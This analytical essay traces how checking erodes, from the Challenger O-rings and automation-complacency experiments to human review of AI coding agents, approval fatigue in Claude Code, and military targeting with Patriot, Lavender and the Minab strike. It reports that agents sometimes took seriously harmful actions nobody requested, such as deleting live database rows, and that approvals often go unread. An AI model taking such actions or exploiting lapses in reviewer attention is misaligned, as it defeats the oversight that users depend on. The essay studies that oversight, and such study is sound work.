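Twenty-four safe flights rule out only loss rates above about 12%, and nobody at NASA thought the risk was near that high. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. He asked where the managers got their "fantastic faith in the machinery". They could not have got it from the flight record, because 24 safe flights were likely on either estimate.

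| True loss rate | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The shuttle's record was only 1.27 times as likely if the managers were right as if the engineers were. Someone who began by giving the two estimates equal odds should then have been 56% confident in the managers' figure. To rule out a loss rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, NASA would have needed 299 flights in a row without a loss. The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two flights ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68.

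Barkett and colleagues call the inference from past success to safety "logically invalid". That is a little too strong, because each safe flight is some evidence of safety, though very weak evidence when the feared event is rare. The condition of the rings was much more informative than the number of safe returns, and it suggested that flying was unsafe.

NASA officials were reassured that erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin for loads the designers did not foresee. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The formula for predicting erosion was also imprecise, since some of the measurements it was fitted to were twice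 as high as its curve.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI tool. If an operator checks 24 outputs and finds them all correct, this rules out only error rates above about 12%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the operator would need to check 299 outputs and find no errors. Outputs that nobody checked do not count, even if nobody complained about them.

### Near misses and gradual change in experiments

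Experiments have tested parts of this account and found that people tend to treat near misses as successes rather than warnings. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had people decide whether a simulated Mars rover should drive on through likely bad weather or stop and wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive on, although it had survived by luck. In another of their studies, people judged a manager whose flawed project had escaped failure by chance much more favourably than one whose project had failed.

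In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman had participants approve or reject estimates of the money in a jar, made by people with a financial reason to aim high. Participants approved inflated estimates more often when the figures had risen gradually over many rounds than when they had jumped. NASA's limit also moved gradually, but the participants were judging possible cheating by strangers, not a technical fault of their own. The study also needs independent replication more than most, because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation into data in other papers. She has denied manipulating data.

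### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Researchers usually study these organisations after a disaster, and no commission investigates those that accepted similar faults but never had an accident. Researchers then look back for the decisions that led to the disaster, and they nearly always find some. Vaughan believes that this kind of hindsight misled the Commission itself. Of the 15 working engineers on the call before the launch, it heard testimony only from the seven who had opposed launching.

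Sedlar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues report that the review found consistent evidence of normalization in all of these industries. But it gathered studies that had set out to apply the concept, so it was almost certain to find such evidence. The review shows that normalization occurs in many kinds of work, but not how common it is or how often it ends badly. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own cases, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly.

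NASA's records suggest that accepting a known risk is a poor predictor of disaster. The shuttle could not fly until engineers had declared the remaining risk in every component acceptable. Hundreds of those components could have destroyed the shuttle, but very few ever did.

The objection is weaker against the claim that standards loosened. NASA's original expectation for the O-rings was on record before the first flight, and the limits that later replaced it were also recorded. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly called the reasoning behind the continued flights "mistakenly accepted". Anyone who had compared the current limit with the first one could have seen the change at the time, without knowing that an accident would follow.

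Feynman also looked at the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so the accident gave no reason to suspect them. NASA seems to have begun with a rule that an engine could fly for a given time only if two others had run for twice as long without failing. For some turbine blades, it later set the limit at the running time at which cracks had appeared in a test. It also stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke.

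He found no such decline in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the programs as an adversary would, and treated any error it found at that late stage as serious. The software teams worked for the same agency, but they kept to this standard despite pressure and a run of past successes, which managers had cited as a reason to cut back the expensive tests.

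## Why does checking weaken when an AI tool usually works?

NASA's software testers kept treating late errors as serious after years of success. Most people who monitor a reliable system find it hard to stay that vigilant, even with no deadline. Psychologists first measured the problem in simulated cockpits, and something similar may now be happening to programmers who approve the work of AI agents. The evidence is hard to interpret because people also check a tool less when they have good reason to trust it.

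### The cockpit experiments

NASA's aviation incident-reporting system had used "complacency" as a category since the 1970s, but nobody had shown in an experiment that complacency made people perform worse. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple flight simulation on a PC. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

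The system's reliability stayed at either a high or a low level for some people, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the varying system. When monitoring was their only task, however, people did it very well whether or not the reliability varied.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had reported an experiment of the same design a year earlier, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automated system caught 14 of them at the high setting and nine at the low one, and participants had ten seconds to notice each one it missed. People working with variable reliability caught more than 80% of these after the fourth block, while the catch rate of those working with constant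 reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable-reliability group.

The researchers were surprised that, when a system's reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference. People whose system missed seven malfunctions in every block were about as inattentive as people whose system missed two. The researchers explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and reinforce that view each time it behaves the same way. A system whose reliability keeps changing prevents people from forming a fixed view. An AI tool's uneven performance might likewise keep its users alert, but only if they notice when it does badly.

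The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which linked complacency to competing tasks, also found that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### When looking less often is the right choice

Anyone who checks a reliable system only occasionally will miss some of its failures but may still be using their time well, so a missed failure does not prove that someone was monitoring badly.

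Suppose failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, each does harm worth h per hour until someone notices it, and each look costs k. A person who looks every T hours leaves a failure unnoticed for T/2 on average, so

cost per hour = k/T + λhT/2

This is lowest when

T* = √(2k / λh)

If each check costs $1 and an unnoticed failure does $200 of harm per hour, an operator whose system fails once an hour minimizes the total cost by checking every six minutes. An operator whose system fails only once in 100 hours should check once an hour. Each failure then goes unnoticed for half an hour on average instead of three minutes, but the total cost falls from $20 an hour to $2. An observer who measured only how long failures went unnoticed would call the second operator complacent, although both are checking at the best interval for their system.

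The same reasoning applies to the cockpit task. A malfunction lasted ten seconds if no one noticed it, so a participant who glanced at the dials every 30 seconds would have caught about a third of them. Glancing every 12 seconds would have caught about 83%. A low catch rate may mean only that people looked less often, which is sensible if they have more valuable things to do. The researchers had told everyone to focus on the two manual tasks.

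Even so, people in the 1992 experiment do not seem to have monitored efficiently. By the formula, those whose system missed seven malfunctions per block should have looked nearly twice as often as those whose system missed two. They apparently did not, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a real difference. The stronger evidence is that people with the variable system caught many more malfunctions and did no worse at steering or managing fuel. The others could probably have watched more closely with little harm to their other tasks.

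To call someone complacent, a researcher needs to know how much checking would have been best. That is easy to work out in a simulation, where the experimenter sets the failure rate, but harder in an office, where people usually have to check the system's work to learn how often it fails.

### Why people miss rare errors

A reviewer can look at every output and still overlook errors because there are so few of them. People searching for something miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which is known as the *low-prevalence effect*. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated it with simulated baggage. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in radiologists, airport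 screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

As an AI tool improves, its mistakes become rarer, so the people checking for them may catch a smaller share.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, with their criterion shifting by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

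A shift of this kind can be reasonable. Take a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, who misses 16% of errors when half of all outputs are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes overall with a criterion of about 1.5. With that criterion, the reviewer misses 68% of the errors but raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of sound outputs. This is the best policy if a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm. If a missed error does 19 times as much harm, the reviewer should not move the criterion. In medicine or airport security, where a miss can kill someone, people who adjust their criterion to how often targets appear are likely to end up too lenient.

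Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. Inattention can look like a lenient criterion, because someone who is not really looking will usually answer that nothing is there. If the reviewer in the example passed every second output unread, the share of errors caught would drop from 84% to 42% and the false alarm rate from 16% to 8%. In a signal detection analysis, the criterion would move from 0 to 0.8 and sensitivity would fall from 2 to 1.2, even though the reviewer judged the outputs they read exactly as before. Since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in sensitivity, this kind of skipping is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

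Their analysis also suggests that the effect may be weaker in ordinary work. It was larger when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. People who review AI output seldom get such prompt feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people have even done the opposite, counting milder cases as targets when clear ones became rare. A reviewer with an excellent tool and no feedback might conceivably become stricter.

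Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues tested the effect in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), using a simulated AI tool and no feedback. Online participants looked for a T among L-like shapes, and the tool drew a box around whatever it identified as a T. In the main experiment, with 208 people, the tool was right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. Participants' overall accuracy rose with the tool's accuracy.

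The informative cases were images with no T in which the tool had boxed an L. Participants only had to look inside the box to spot this mistake. Nearly everyone caught it when the tool was right half the time, but significantly fewer did when it was right 95% of the time. The evidence is thin because each person with the 95% tool saw only two such mistakes. In a follow-up with 587 people and tools that were 70% to 90% accurate, people using more accurate tools again tended to catch a smaller share of these mistakes, but the trend was not significant.

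People also searched less carefully where the tool had found nothing. Participants without the tool found about 74% of the Ts, while those with it found fewer than 70% of the Ts it overlooked, however accurate it was overall. Among people whose tool was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly.

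A better tool can still let fewer errors through, even if people check its output less well. In the baggage task, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose fourfold, so 12.5 times fewer targets got through. But managers who don't account for weaker checking will underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose a tool is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers miss 10% of its errors, so 2% of outputs go out wrong. The supplier then cuts the error rate to 1%. A manager who assumes that reviewers will perform as before expects 0.1% of outputs to go out wrong, and promises customers that rate. If the reviewers now miss 40% of errors, 0.4% go out wrong, which is a fivefold improvement but four times the promised rate.

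### Seven months of code review

Participants in laboratory studies don't risk their careers on the result, and they stop after an hour or two. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed working programmers for up to seven months in 2025. On the code-hosting site GitHub, programmers propose changes to a project by submitting *pull requests*, which other people review before the changes go in. AI agents now submit them too. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, and ordered each person's reviews by how much experience they had at the time.

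| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half shows a smaller change, with approvals rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. Even at the end, most reviews were not approvals. Reviewers often left comments without giving a verdict.

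To test whether reviewers were becoming more lenient towards everyone, the researchers looked at pull requests written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of human pull requests and 30.7% of those from AI agents. By June, the human approval rate had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents. General leniency cannot explain this reversal. However, the two groups of reviewers only partly overlapped, so the comparison does not follow the same individuals.

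Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have had too much to review. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting the code less because earlier approvals had caused no trouble. The researchers favour habituation combined with a growing workload, but do not rule out justified trust.

The researchers argue that reviewers were checking less, mainly because their comments declined along with their objections. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut back most on comments (a correlation of −0.56). If reviewers had merely learned to trust the agents, the researchers say, they would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

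That argument is weak because better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers would find less to write about. The reviewers whose approvals rose most would again be those whose comments fell most. Trust can also be justified when people inspect less closely, because under the break-even rule a reviewer should put less effort into checking once errors become rare enough. Comments are also an indirect measure of scrutiny, since someone can study a change for an hour and approve it without commenting.

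The timing offers a better argument for habituation. All four main agents received updates during 2025, so if better code had caused the rise, approvals should have depended on the date. Instead they depended on how many agent pull requests a person had already reviewed, and the date made little difference. But a person's experience grows as time passes, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two effects. Experience might also improve the code, because programmers who assign tasks to an agent may learn which ones it does well and how to describe them. They would then have good reason to approve more of the results.

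The workload explanation rests mostly on waiting times. The typical wait between an agent's pull request and a person's review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of that person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. This suggests a growing backlog, but the data don't separate the time the reviewer spent reading from the rest of the wait. Longer waits were also not clearly linked to more approvals.

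The median pull request did not shrink, so reviewers were not approving more just because they had less to read, but the changes could still have become simpler. The rise was clear only for GitHub Copilot, at nine percentage points. The figures for the other agents were smaller and compatible with no change.

The data don't include a direct measure of code quality. If the approved code contained as many faults in July as in January, the reviewers' standards had drifted, but if it contained half as many, they may have been right to check less. The laboratory work and the drop in comments make some loss of scrutiny plausible, but the study cannot show that it was unjustified.

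### From approving each step to stepping in

Code review happens after an agent has finished, but some operators also supervise the agent as it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change before it went ahead. Users could also let it act without asking and interrupt if something went wrong.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble.

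If that is right, a fall in approvals is weak evidence about how closely users check, because they have moved their effort elsewhere. But interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance too. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who have switched off approvals can no longer stop a bad step by refusing it, so some interruptions merely replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering. And people who still use a product after 750 sessions probably liked it more than most users did from the start.

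Unlike the GitHub study, Anthropic's figures for its own staff include a measure of how well the work turned out. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the pattern to expect if trust is justified, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent, but the evidence on what happens to such approvals partly supports the conclusion.

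### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The two figures may not be comparable, so they do not establish a trend.

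If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that checking has weakened. Measuring scrutiny requires planting a command that nobody should approve.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers, whom a research company had recruited for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated program that classifies commands as safe or unsafe blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only six of the 116 it missed.

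Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. By the break-even rule, dangerous commands would have to be more than three times as common late in a session for the check to be worth making.

These figures may not apply directly to developers at work, because the testers used a test environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. With almost no loss at stake, their best choice under the break-even rule would be to approve everything. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they did not know that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Developers protecting their own work would probably catch more than 13.6%, though nobody knows how many more.

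The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because testers had nothing to lose at the start either. Another possible explanation is that the later group included more people who had never paid much attention. Testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 requests sooner than careful ones, which could have skewed the later group unless the planted command appeared at a randomly chosen point.

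In the announcement, Anthropic was also justifying a change to Claude Code, which would by default stop asking most users for permission and rely on the classifier instead. To support this, Anthropic had to show only that the classifier did better than typical users did with the existing requests. It did not compare the classifier with rested people who had fewer and more important decisions to make. Anthropic had acknowledged in its earlier post that the switch was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves each action carefully. In a test at that time, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted.

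Real sessions offer some evidence that manual approval lets serious harm through. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of task they were doing.

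The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. The comparison is not exact, since people may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but the difference makes it unlikely that they had stopped paying attention altogether. Users see a plan before the work starts and can judge it against what they wanted, whereas a permission request interrupts the work over one command out of dozens, and the right answer is nearly always yes.

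### Where urgency could come in

None of these studies measures urgency directly. The cockpit participants had a fixed amount of time, and neither the GitHub data nor Anthropic's records show which people had a deadline.

The closest link to urgency is the finding that complacency depends on competing tasks. People under production pressure often have several jobs to do at once, as the cockpit participants did when they stopped watching the dials. However, the researchers did not vary how urgent the other jobs were. For the low-prevalence effect, the one relevant comparison suggests that haste may not matter much. Caruso and colleagues had expected a larger shift in studies with tight time limits, but found no significant difference between studies with limits under six seconds and those with no limit. They suspect that the studies with short limits also used simpler images, which could have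 hidden an effect.

Pressure might instead lead people to remove a check. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who used the classifier produced about 25% more pull requests than those who did not. Keener developers may have been quicker to adopt it, but if even part of the gain came from having fewer interruptions, permission requests slow work enough to matter to a team that is behind schedule. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written standing rules that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Gusto said it had adopted the classifier because fatigue with the requests was pushing its engineers to bypass them entirely. Such changes are at least easier to detect than fading attention, because a colleague can find a standing rule in a settings file, whereas an approval looks the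 same in the log whether or not anyone read the command.

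## What happened when militaries needed targets quickly?

Programmers who turn off an agent's permission requests save time but risk damaging some files. In 2002, US Army guidance gave similar standing permission to Patriot, a system that shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft, by making automatic engagement the default. In this mode, Patriot fires on anything that meets set criteria unless a soldier intervenes. The next year, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

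Patriot follows fixed rules and is not AI in the current sense, but its crews, like any operator, had to choose between acting on the machine's classification and checking it first. More recent cases in Gaza and Iran involve AI more directly, but the evidence is weaker because militaries keep their targeting records secret and most people who describe the cases do so anonymously.

### Patriot's default setting

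A Patriot crew can identify each radar track itself, using the track's position, speed and electronic emissions and the reply from an aircraft's identification transponder. It can also let the system identify the tracks, and then either confirm each shot or let the system fire by itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that the Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster. Speed mattered because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide.

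A British inquiry into the loss of a Tornado jet in Iraq, in which two airmen died, found that the Patriot air defense system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew therefore believed that they were the target, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The Army already had reason to doubt such classifications. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army, writes that operational tests before the war had shown that the system misclassified tracks. He adds that neither new software nor new procedures had properly fixed the problem. In his account, the Army left a known fault in place. This differs from the O-ring case, in which NASA raised its limit step by step.

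In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a campaign in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. It counted nine engagements with ballistic missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of the 11 targets it shot at, or 18%, were friendly. That figure is more relevant to a crew than the error rate per flight, about 1 in 20,000, because a crew decides whether to fire only after the system has called a track hostile.

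In a war with 500 enemy missiles and only 1,000 friendly flights, a system that wrongly fired on one friendly flight in 20,000 would be expected to hit 0.05 friendly aircraft, and its crew could safely trust almost every alarm. Automatic mode may have suited the heavy missile attack the Army had prepared for. In Iraq, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, so an alarm was much more likely to be wrong and checking it mattered much more.

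Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have prevented all of these incidents. In some of them, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a soldier confirmed the shot at a misidentified track. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, which they trace to the automatic default, Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, and training that relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Crews had learned to react quickly and to trust the system.

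### What the Navy did differently

The Navy's Aegis system can do nearly everything Patriot can, including firing without human input, but the Navy organised its use differently. Several qualified officers and sailors take part in identifying each track, and they can identify it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. They can also switch on its automatic functions separately, for example by letting Aegis query the transponders of all aircraft in one area without letting it fire.

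Training could help because people who practise identifying tracks by hand can check the machine's identification against their own. In the puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation followed fewer of the flawed recommendations. The Navy also told its crews in a 1991 training manual that the identification equipment might be malfunctioning.

The same manual shows how a written standard can make allowance for urgency. If an aircraft did not give the correct reply, the crew was to send as many friendly aircraft as possible to look at it. But if time was short, the burden of proof shifted to the unidentified aircraft, and the rule was that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

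By then, Aegis had been involved in a worse disaster than Patriot's. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships to carry the system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. More trust in Aegis would have saved the airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

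The comparison of Patriot and Aegis shows that two services with similar machines taught their crews to rely on them to different degrees, and that each approach failed under stress in its own way. It therefore doesn't show that people should always have more control. It also can't show how much of the difference in accidents came from training, because Patriot defended ground forces under crowded skies while Aegis defended ships, and there were too few accidents to separate the causes.

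*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes both the Vincennes and the 2003 incidents to military software developers knowing too little about how crews use their software. It draws on an earlier failure in February 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for so long that its tracking had become imprecise. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that any crew would run the computer for that long without a restart. A more careful culture among the crews would not have helped, because they lacked the specialists' knowledge of the fault.

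The two explanations for what happened in 2003 are compatible. Crews needed better judgement partly because the software misclassified aircraft, and their training would have mattered less if the software had been better.

### Lavender

Patriot crews had little time because a missile might have been about to hit them. Several Israeli intelligence officers said the time pressure in Gaza came from commanders who wanted more human targets to bomb.

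+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham also published on the Hebrew site Local Call, relies on the accounts of six officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. All six said they had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. According to the officers, a system called Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

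In earlier wars, the sources said, the army marked a person for bombing at home only if he was a senior commander, and an officer first had to confirm his identity and address by hand. After the attack, the army extended the practice to members of the armed wings of any rank. Officers could not investigate tens of thousands of people one at a time, so the army needed an automated list.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that 90% had been marked correctly. The army then approved the lists for wide use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had picked someone.

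Many operators never collect evidence this good. If the sample contained 300 people, chance would have shifted the result by only three or four percentage points either way. But the sample could only estimate the error rate, so commanders still had to judge whether one error in ten was acceptable when deciding whether to kill someone. According to the sources, they knew the rate and accepted it.

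The remaining review was very brief. One officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man, and reviewed dozens a day. Common Dreams quoted him as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The check was also poorly suited to catching Lavender's most common error. B. said that most of its mistakes happened because a suspect had given his phone to someone else, such as a son, an older brother or "just a random man". These people are all male, so listening for a man's voice would not reveal the mistake. In the break-even formula, d was therefore close to zero for this type of error, and even a perfectly attentive reviewer doing the same check would have caught hardly any more.

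The 90% figure also depended on the cut-off score at which a person became a target, which the sources said the army changed. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 names. One source recalled constant pressure from above to "bring us more targets."

Suppose that 10,000 people score above a strict cut-off and 10% of them are misidentified. Lowering the cut-off adds another 10,000 people, of whom 30% are misidentified. The error rate for the whole list is now 20%, but a commander who still relies on a sample from the original list will believe it is 10%.

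Someone approved the tool after seeing the figure from the sample. If commanders then lowered the cut-off because they had run out of names, they accepted more error without any evidence that the tool had improved, which is the closest this account comes to a drift in standards.

### Two kinds of tolerance

The army's tolerance for misidentified targets was separate from its limit on how many bystanders a strike could kill when the target was correct. +972's sources said that, in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

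In 100 strikes on supposed junior militants, an identification error rate of 10% would mean ten attacks on the wrong person. Even if Lavender identified every target correctly, a limit of 15 bystanders per strike would permit up to 1,500 bystander deaths. This is the maximum allowed, not an estimate of how many people died. A more accurate tool would not have lowered it, because the limit depended on how much harm the military chose to accept, not on what the system could do.

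### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the system in question a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

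Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it had not verified their claims. Outsiders cannot examine the sample or learn how its reviewers decided who was a militant. The six officers may not be typical, and people who regret what they did may prefer to blame their superiors. But the officers supported one another's accounts, and some described conduct of their own that reflected badly on them.

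*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, tries to reconcile the military's account with the officers'. Their accounts of how targets were reviewed are easy to reconcile, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. A directive can require an independent examination of every target while the person responsible spends 20 seconds on each. The two sides conflict more directly over whether Lavender's function was to predict who was a militant, and the public evidence does not settle that.

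### The American case for speed

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, adopted a general policy of accepting that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system does what its makers or users intend. The strategy also lets officials waive requirements not set by statute, which would include many of the department's own rules.

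There is a serious case for accepting less testing when a tool is needed urgently, because people may die for lack of it while testing continues. If a new system would save ten soldiers a month, a six-month review means 60 more deaths, and the review is worthwhile only if it can be expected to prevent more harm than that. At Dhahran, the corrected software arrived the day after the missile struck, so a military that distributed patches faster might have saved 28 people. Such losses are part of k in the break-even formula, so they can justify a higher threshold in wartime.

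By the same reasoning, a general rule is flawed because the error rate and the harm from each error are very different for a program that summarises supply records and one that helps choose what to bomb. The strategy compares the risks once, for the whole department. An officer who wants more time to test a particular tool has to argue against a conclusion the leadership has already reached, much as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before Challenger's last launch.

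Still, this is a change in the written standard, not drift, and it does not prove that any unit has since accepted more errors from its tools.

Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, had already cut the staff who do some of the checking. In May 2025, he signed a memo that roughly halved the Pentagon's operational testing office, which oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The memo left the office with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior official. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and delayed weapons deliveries.

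He made a deeper cut to the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths, reducing them by 90% according to a report from the broadcaster NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). In a 2019 law, Congress had directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties after a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Biden administration then created a programme to do it. The teams worked with commanders to plan strikes and made sure that targets were military sites. If the number of targets stays the same, the remaining staff can spend only a tenth as much time on each one or review only one in ten.

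*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, from The Public's Radio, reports that shortly after the United States went to war with Iran, Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement" and said they interfere with winning. He does not seem to regard such limits mainly as protection against mistakes.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack, put the number of children killed at over 100, and called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

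The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military investigation found that the United States was responsible and that officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used outdated intelligence to create the coordinates. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an error on the target list.

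The laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. The word "feasible" allows some room for urgency, since a precaution may be possible in a planned attack but not in a sudden one. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the United States clearly fell short of this duty and that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

The strike was planned. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that a fixed site like the Minab base would probably have been on a list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had reviewed. People would normally look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If something seemed odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab, where the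 newer images showed additional walls and a separate entrance.

### Warnings and "expediency"

The Pentagon's software for developing targets also had built-in alerts that prompted users to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN investigation. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

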